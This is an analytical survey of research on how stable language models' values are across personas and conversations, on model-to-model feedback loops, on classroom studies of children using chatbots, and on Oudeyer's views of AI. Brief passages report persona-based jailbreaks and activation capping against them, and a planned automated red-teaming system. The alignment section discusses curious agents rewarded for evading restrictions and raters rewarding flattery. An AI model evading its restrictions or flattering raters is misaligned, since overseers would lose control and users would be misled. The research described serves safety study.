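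The researchers tested 21 LLMs from six families. Prompts told each model to play two sets of personas: 60 characters from Tolkien and 50 well-known real people, such as Marilyn Monroe and Joseph Stalin. A second copy of the model played a user and opened a chat on chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke. After three more messages, the first copy answered an item from the personal values questionnaire. They also ran the test with no persona.

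The experiments use two measures borrowed from psychology. Rank-order stability measures how well characters keep their order on one value, such as whether Gandalf is more benevolent than Gimli after every chat. Ipsative stability measures how well one character keeps its order of values, such as whether Gandalf always puts benevolence above tradition. Both are correlations, so 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The two measures can differ widely.

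| Character | Benevolence after chess | Benevolence after jokes | Tradition after both | Power after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Frodo | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Gimli | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Every character ranks benevolence first, tradition second and power third after both chats, so ipsative stability is 1. But Gandalf goes from the most benevolent of the three characters to the least, and the rank-order stability of benevolence is −1. In the real study, the researchers averaged rank-order stability over all ten values and every pair of topics.

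Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral, was the best model on every measure. The table compares it with people whom psychologists had tested twice, years apart.

| Measure | Best model | People, ages 10 to 12 | People, ages 20 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order, Tolkien characters | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Rank-order, real people | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Ipsative, no persona | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

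Kovač and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the models. The people had two or eight years to change between tests, while for the models only the topic changed. The models were also playing established characters, and a set that includes both Gandalf and Sauron should be easy to rank consistently. A model that scores below the human figures is therefore less stable than people, but a higher score doesn't show that a model is as stable as people. Mixtral's 0.84 is good evidence only that it is more stable than other models.

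When the researchers extended the chat from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability on the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, with most of the drop occurring by message 35. Ipsative stability stayed high. The researchers confirmed that rank-order stability fell because the characters were drifting towards one shared set of values. They suspect that training models to be assistants causes this drift.

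This result complicates the superposition metaphor. Mixtral ranks its values in much the same order after different chats when it has no persona, and any persona it is given gradually fades. That looks more like a default character that can play roles than a collection of equal perspectives. The two papers don't contradict each other, because scores can shift significantly without changing order, but the second is more compatible with the idea that a model has typical values.

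### Newer models and longer conversations

The scores from 2024 are badly out of date. The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* tests newer models on a new set of 50 personas. The highest rank-order stability is 0.813, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, followed by 0.810 for Llama-3.3-70B. The rise isn't due to an easier test, since the Flowers Team made the contexts longer and more varied and gave each persona a different one, and Mixtral now scores only 0.281. Size seems to matter a great deal, since the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the top Qwen model score 0.060 and 0.286. The leaderboard lists no GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

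So the claim that all models fall below people no longer holds. But the leaderboard also shows whether a model's answers have the structure that Schwartz's theory predicts, in which answers to items about the same value correlate. Psychologists look for more than 0.90 on one standard index of fit, and the best model on the list scores 0.845. A stable score for "benevolence" may therefore not measure quite the same thing in a model as it does in people.

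Other groups have also found instability in more recent models, though of different kinds. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, changed only the order of the questions in personality tests, 250 times per model. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, responses had a standard deviation of over 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Larger models were more consistent, while step-by-step reasoning generally made answers less consistent. The researchers suggest that LLMs may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, but a variation of about a third of a point is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

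*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines models' internal activity instead of asking them questions. The researchers recorded this activity in three open models as they played 275 roles, and found a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. They then tracked the models' positions along this direction in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Models further from the assistant were more likely to answer harmful requests. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well, so much of this "drift" may be a response to that message rather than something that builds up by itself. Limiting how far the activity could move along this direction reduced harmful answers to prompts that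 use a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of ability.

Coding looks less safe in Ding, Yu and colleagues' *ContextEcho* (2026), which uses real sessions with hundreds or thousands of steps. The researchers copied a session at various points and asked the copy unrelated questions, such as its favourite programming language. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might say "Python" and explain why. In 17 of 23 models, answers after the real session scored at least 0.30 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like they were than answers after meaningless filler of the same length. The change often came early and did not grow steadily. However, naming a favourite language is a change in manner and weak evidence that a model's values have changed.

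In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), Atif, Saha and Choudhury found that personas played by language models more often fail to express their assigned values from the start than change later. They built about 1,200 personas from real answers to the World Values Survey and had them discuss topics such as retirement age and farmers' water use. On a strict measure, only 44 to 45 percent of the personas expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 32 percent with the small model Gemma-4-E4B. Only 1.9 to 6.4 percent changed later. In a smaller test, GPT-4o's figure rose to 71 percent when the researchers gave the personas just their assigned values, without details such as age, country and religion.

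The low rate of change is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because Atif and colleagues compared each persona's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two and averages only about six. The personas also carried a summary of their earlier discussions into each new one, whereas Mixtral had no such reminder in Kovač's chats. Still, the finding shows that value stability doesn't measure how well a model plays a character. A model asked to play Gandalf can have perfectly stable values without ever adopting his, which makes it useless for the role.

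### The case for coherent preferences

The strongest challenge to the superposition view is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They repeatedly made LLMs choose between two outcomes, then checked whether a single scale of desirability could account for the choices. The scale fit the choices of larger models better, and these models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, and that these include unwelcome values, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others.

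Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that such results depend heavily on the design of the test. A model that must choose between two groups of people will rank them even if it would have expressed no preference when given that option.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. A model's rankings of outcomes could be coherent within each conversation but differ between a chat about chess and a chat about jokes. Where the measurements overlap, the leaderboard results support Mazeika and colleagues, at least on the effect of model size. "LLMs have no stable values" was a reasonable summary of the models of 2023, but it is too strong for the larger models released since.

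### From answers to conduct

Even a perfectly stable questionnaire score would not show how a model acts. In 2024, Kovač and colleagues tested models' actions with three small role-playing tasks. In one, the model plays a Tolkien character who meets beggars of different races and gives each of them 0 to 10 coins. In another, the character finds a lost bag and can keep or return it. In the third, the model plays a real person who plans a schedule and decides how much time to give to religion. The highest rank-order stability was 0.31 for donations, 0.16 for the bag and 0.68 for religion.

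The researchers then tested whether characters who claimed to be benevolent gave more coins. In the more stable models, these characters did give more, and characters who valued power gave less. But the correlation between benevolence and giving stayed below 0.3 even for Mixtral, so benevolence explained less than a tenth of the variation in giving. This was also a generous test, because the characters gave imaginary coins, which is still only answering a question.

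*ContextEcho* comes closer to real work, and its results are mixed. After long coding sessions, models were more likely to break the requested format when asked in an ordinary chat for a single command with no introduction. But they used their tools more accurately when they continued the same coding task, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the useful information still in the context. The personality questions alone would not have shown this improvement.

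Questionnaires are good for catching inconsistency. If a model answers the same question differently after a conversation about chess than after one about jokes, nobody should quote either answer as the model's values. Questionnaires are much worse at predicting what a model will do, even when its answers are consistent. To find out whether a model will return a lost wallet's contents or delete someone's files, researchers have to put it in a situation where it can do so, and vary the context there too.

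### When models read and learn from each other

Small shifts might matter more when one model's output becomes another's input. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 LLM calls. Each call rephrased the text, continued it or took inspiration from it. The researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted a line predicting the final value from the first:

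$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{initial value}$$

If *s* is near zero, every chain ends up in about the same place whatever its starting text, and the researchers call that place an attractor. Attractors were stronger for open-ended instructions than for rephrasing, and stronger for toxicity than for length. The distribution of texts after many steps often differed from the distribution after one, so testing single replies can miss where a chain ends up.

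Ko and Geiping (2026) found something similar in debates between models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, copies of the same model settled into a recognisable style of their own over 20 turns, whatever the topic. When different models debated, Claude Haiku's partners tended to shift towards its style, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards the style of its partners.

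The Flowers team has also studied what happens when models train on each other's writing. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), Kovač, Perez and colleagues trained a fresh model in each of 20 generations on a mixture of human posts and posts by earlier models. Quality and variety often declined, and the size of the decline depended on the human data. Posts with more varied wording led to larger declines, while better-written posts and posts with more varied meanings generally led to smaller ones. These effects mostly stayed within each source. In a test that mixed Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia, only 3 of 21 significant effects crossed from one source to another.

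Political lean also shifted. Starting from tweets by US senators, the models produced more neutral tweets and fewer extreme ones over the generations. On average, strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing collections of tweets became milder, moderately left-wing ones moved further left, and moderately right-wing ones ended up on the left. The models had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the experiment had no way to reject a model that wrote worse than the previous one, though a real company would probably not release such a model.

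## Classroom studies and public statements on AI's uses and risks

The Flowers team's latest classroom studies look at what schoolchildren do with text written by language models. The team's work in schools began before chatbots, with software that chooses maths exercises by learning progress, much as the AIBO robot chose between biting and bashing.

### Maths exercises chosen by learning progress

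In the KidLearn project, children aged 7 and 8 practise arithmetic on a tablet by playing shop. The screen shows an object with a price, and the child drags notes and coins to pay for it or to give change. An algorithm called ZPDES (Zone of Proximal Development and Empirical Success) picks the next exercise. The "zone of proximal development" is Vygotsky's term for what a child cannot yet do alone but can do with help. Clément, Roy and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013) and tried it in 11 schools.

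The "bandits" in the title are slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to spend some money trying them all before favouring one. ZPDES is in the same position with exercises, except that the payout is the child's progress, and it dries up once the child has mastered the exercise. The algorithm works like this:

1. A teaching expert arranges the exercises by type and level, and decides what a child must master before harder ones open. The child starts with a small open set.
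2. ZPDES draws an exercise from the open set at random, with better odds for the kinds that have a higher weight. A fixed share of the odds is equal for all of them, so it keeps trying the neglected ones.
3. After the child answers, it calculates recent progress on that kind of exercise from the last *d* attempts:

$$r = \text{success rate in the last } d/2 \text{ attempts} - \text{success rate in the } d/2 \text{ before}$$

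4. It shrinks the old weight a little and adds a multiple of *r*, so recent progress counts most.
5. When the child's success rate across the open set is high enough, it opens something harder. It can also close exercises that the child has mastered.

Suppose a girl has tried eight exercises each in addition, subtraction and decimals. She got all the addition exercises right and all the decimal ones wrong. In subtraction, she got one of the first four right and three of the last four. Her progress is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for subtraction and zero for the other two, so ZPDES will mostly give her subtraction.

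Choosing exercises by progress alone can leave a student stuck. If additions are too easy for her, ZPDES stops offering them, but she may need the harder additions to open the next level of subtraction. ZPDES then raises the weight of the exercises she needs. The formula also has the weakness that Chartouny and colleagues pointed out in robots. If she starts to forget her additions, *r* turns negative and their weight falls.

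Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues' *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2024) reports the main trial, a randomised trial with 265 children from 24 classes around Bordeaux. ZPDES chose the exercises for 144 children, while the other 121 followed a fixed sequence of 27 activities designed by an expert in maths teaching and moved on when they got three out of four exercises right. About half the children in each group could also choose which of two objects to buy or sell, a choice that did not affect the difficulty. The children had four sessions over two weeks and took a 20-point test at the start and the end.

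The average score rose from 6.74 to 9.38 with ZPDES and from 6.83 to 8.36 with the fixed sequence. That is a worthwhile difference for two weeks, although the method accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in how much children improved. Choosing an object seemed to help children who had ZPDES and to hold back those on the fixed sequence, but this result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

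ZPDES beat one sensible fixed sequence in the trial, but that doesn't establish that learning progress was the reason. Children on the fixed sequence had to pass each activity before they saw the next, while ZPDES let them move around, and after about 15 exercises they were doing harder and more varied work. An algorithm that picked at random from the same available activities would have given them much of that freedom, but the trial didn't include one. In the team's robot arm experiment, random choice did about as well as choice based on learning progress.

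The evidence on motivation is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Neither the algorithm nor the choice of object significantly affected scores on the motivation questionnaire, although children using ZPDES should have been more motivated if progress is rewarding in itself. Children who could choose an object reported feeling better during the sessions. In an interview with Vernet (2021), *Mind of an AI*, Oudeyer said KidLearn's benefits came with higher intrinsic motivation, a claim these scores barely support. He also said the team was working with education companies to bring the approach to French primary schools on a large scale, in a project called Adaptiv'Maths.

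### Training children to ask questions

ZPDES makes the decisions for the child, but in other research the team has tried to get children to do the exploring. In *Pedagogical Agents for Fostering Question-Asking Skills in Children*, Alaimi, Law and colleagues (2020) used an on-screen character that gave primary school pupils a hint about something a text had left out. For example, after a text about living conditions on Mars, the hint might be "using powerful spaceships", and the child had to turn it into a question. Children who trained this way got better at asking such questions without help.

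Someone had to write these hints by hand for every text. In *GPT-3-driven pedagogical agents for training children's curious question-asking skills*, Abdelghani, Wang and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write them instead and tested the results on 75 children aged 9 and 10. One group got handwritten hints that each led to a particular question. A second got the same kind of hints from GPT-3, and a third got more open GPT-3 hints that could lead to several questions. The first two groups did about equally well, and the third did better.

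GPT-3 is long obsolete, and any current model could write such hints. The finding that open hints worked better is more lasting. With 75 children split into three groups, the study could have missed a real difference between the first two, which did "about equally well".

It is also unclear how long the effects of this kind of training last. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a review chapter that Oudeyer co-wrote, describes a later programme that made children better at telling what they knew from what they didn't, but the improvement had disappeared when they were tested again later.

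### What pupils do with a chatbot

Researchers chose the model's task in the GPT-3 study, but pupils who use ChatGPT for homework have to direct it themselves. Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Understanding* that many pupils struggle to do this. Oudeyer gave the main figures in an October 2025 lecture, *IA générative, société et éducation*. The researchers gave 72 pupils aged 13 to 15 six science exercises, a chatbot, and a suggested prompt for each exercise. Some prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The pupils succeeded on 51 percent of the exercises. When the chatbot gave a wrong or incomplete answer, only 8 percent rephrased the question or asked another. Pupils who said they knew ChatGPT's strengths and limits well tended to do worse.

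The team then tested whether a two-hour workshop would help, in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). Pupils learned how LLMs produce text and why they make mistakes, and practised judging and repairing prompts on topics unrelated to the test. Two days later, these pupils and a comparison group did six science exercises with a chatbot. Without knowing it, each pupil got three good prompts and three that lacked key information.

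| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The result for follow-up questions is the clearest. The figures for accepting prompts are harder to interpret, because the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between poor and good prompts. The pupils may have learned to spot bad prompts or just become warier of all prompts. Their final marks were modestly higher, by 1.1 points out of 20 according to Oudeyer's lecture.

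This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. The school's timetable determined which classes went to the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they know that pupils asked more questions but not whether the questions were good. Neither chatbot study tested what pupils could do later without the chatbot.

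In the first study, pupils who rated their own metacognition highly did better, and in his lecture Oudeyer named metacognition and AI literacy as the two things schools should work on. In the workshop study, however, neither the metacognition questionnaire nor the one about AI reliably predicted what pupils did or how well they scored. Metacognition may still matter, but pupils' ratings of their own metacognition seem to be about as poor a guide to their behaviour as a language model's stated values are to its behaviour.

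### Oudeyer's view of AI in society

Oudeyer's essay *AI Acculturation for All* (2026) compares AI to the invention of writing. He calls AI a technology of cultural transmission because a model absorbs the knowledge, beliefs and values in its training texts and then influences those of its users. In the lecture he described this as a challenge for democracy, because today's models mostly reflect the cultures of the United States and China and because propagandists can use them to run large numbers of bots.

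His team's research supports the first half of this idea better than the second. When Perez and colleagues passed texts along chains of models, the models changed the texts, but no people read them whose opinions could shift. Oudeyer also writes that each AI carries a worldview, which simplifies what he found with Kovač and other co-authors. A model's expressed values can change with the topic of the previous chat, so users of the same model may not all encounter the same worldview.

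The essay covers many other harms, including invented references, stereotypes, flattery of the user and dependence on tools that a foreign country could switch off. Oudeyer suggests that the most important may be the harm to people's thinking. He worries about "deskilling", the gradual loss of abilities that people hand over to a machine, and about a double illusion in which users believe both that the machine knows and that they have understood. For deskilling, he cites a Wharton School study in which people with access to AI did worse on simple logic exercises than people without it. This shows that AI can mislead people while they are using it, but deskilling happens over months or years. To measure it, researchers would have to take the AI away and test what people can still do.

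In their chapter, Desvaux and colleagues discuss the effects on learners in more detail. They argue that a chatbot that sounds sure of itself can convince pupils that they have nothing left to find out. It can also overwhelm them with text or spare them effort that would have taught them something, and its unpredictable answers can make them feel less in control of their own questions. Desvaux and colleagues recommend teaching pupils how to use AI, designing chatbots that give hints before answers, and having teachers welcome questions in class. They acknowledge that the research on how LLMs affect curiosity "remains thin" and that much of their argument extrapolates from studies of search engines and other kinds of learning. In the lecture, Oudeyer said more bluntly that, on the whole, we don't know much about AI in schools.

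Oudeyer also praises AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the use of AI to read scrolls that Vesuvius carbonised. He warns that organisations that refuse to use AI may fall behind. He advises users to think before asking, to question the AI as an investigative journalist would, and to check whether they believe an answer only because they like it. He has helped make teaching materials, including a series of short videos, courses for the French digital-skills platform Pix, and a book with Didier Roy, *C'est (pas) moi, c'est l'IA* ("It's (not) me, it's the AI"). The workshop study gives some support to this kind of teaching, at least for teenagers and over two days.

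Some of the essay's claims about the technology are dated. Oudeyer writes that developers train AI to produce the most frequent responses and to please users, but not to tell true from false. This omits reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check, which is now a standard part of training, and his own team trained SOAR on programs that it had checked. He also writes that today's AI is very far from the intelligence of a cat or a bird, which is in tension with his argument in the same essay that human intelligence tests make no sense for AI. In 2021 he told Vernet that nobody can even say an earthworm is more stupid than a human, since each is adapted to its own surroundings.

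### Alignment and agents with their own goals

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means getting a system to do what people intend. In the essay, Oudeyer introduces it more narrowly, as a system of "carrots and sticks" that developers use to keep models from producing stereotypes. He notes that it can backfire, as when image generators depicted Nazi soldiers as Asian women. It also forces developers to make political choices, such as how a model should describe the events at Tiananmen. Oudeyer takes no position in the essay or the lecture on extinction risk from AI or on pausing its development.

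He had worked on a problem closer to the usual meaning much earlier. His *Publications* page lists a 2014 article with Thomas Cederborg that offers a formal framework for learners who have to work out what their teacher wants. In an invented example, a robot puts a red cup on a blue saucer, and its teacher says "good". The teacher might want cups on saucers, red things on blue things, or just a tidier table. The robot would learn nothing by repeating the move, but the teacher's reaction to a green cup would rule out at least one possibility. LLMs that learn from human ratings face the same ambiguity, because a rater who approves of an answer may be rewarding its accuracy or its flattery.

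Autotelic agents raise a different problem because they invent their own goals instead of getting them from a teacher. A developer can test a chess program on chess, but an autotelic agent may come up with goals that nobody thought to test. IMAGINE recombined phrases it had learned to get "feed the cat", which was harmless in a simulated playroom. By the same rule, a household robot that had learned "heat the soup" and "hold the cat" could produce "heat the cat". Its developers could ban such goals, but only the ones somebody had already imagined, and a filter that blocked every unfamiliar goal would remove the reason for building such an agent.

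Learning progress doesn't solve this. It rewards an agent for getting better at anything, so an agent that was quickly getting better at evading its restrictions would receive a large reward. Curious agents also learn by trying things whose results they can't predict, which is fine on a play mat but not in a hospital. But most of the team's agents have been much less free than this argument assumes. MAGELLAN, for example, picks goals from a list that researchers wrote, and all of its mistakes happen in a text world. The argument gets stronger as agents become freer to invent goals and more able to act on them.

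In the 2021 interview, Oudeyer said that robots exploring the ocean floor or Mars would need different curiosity mechanisms from humans, partly to keep them from making dangerous choices. He did not say which mechanisms, and on Mars such choices would mostly endanger the robot itself.

His most direct engagement with AI safety is a plan to use curiosity to find faults in other models. Inria's *Autotelic Exploration for Automatic Evaluation of Large Generative AI Models*, a 2026 call for applications, describes a three-year doctoral project under his supervision. The project would extend ACES, the team's puzzle generator, from programming to many other subjects and to "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The system would keep an archive of tests and attacks. At each step it would pick a type of test to aim for, take examples from the archive, and have an LLM write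 new tests based on them. It would also learn to predict which types of test will be most informative. Another LLM-based step would group the failures into categories that people can understand and write a report on the tested model's strengths and weaknesses.

The project has no results yet. The idea is promising because fixed tests go out of date and can leak into training data, while this system could keep writing new ones. But it would share a problem with LMA3, which used an LLM to judge whether the agent had reached its goals. Any failure the judging model misses won't appear in the report. A long list of faults would be useful to a developer, but a short one could mean either that the model is safe or that the search was poor. The researchers could test the search by planting known faults in a model and comparing how many it finds with how many random prompting finds on the same budget.
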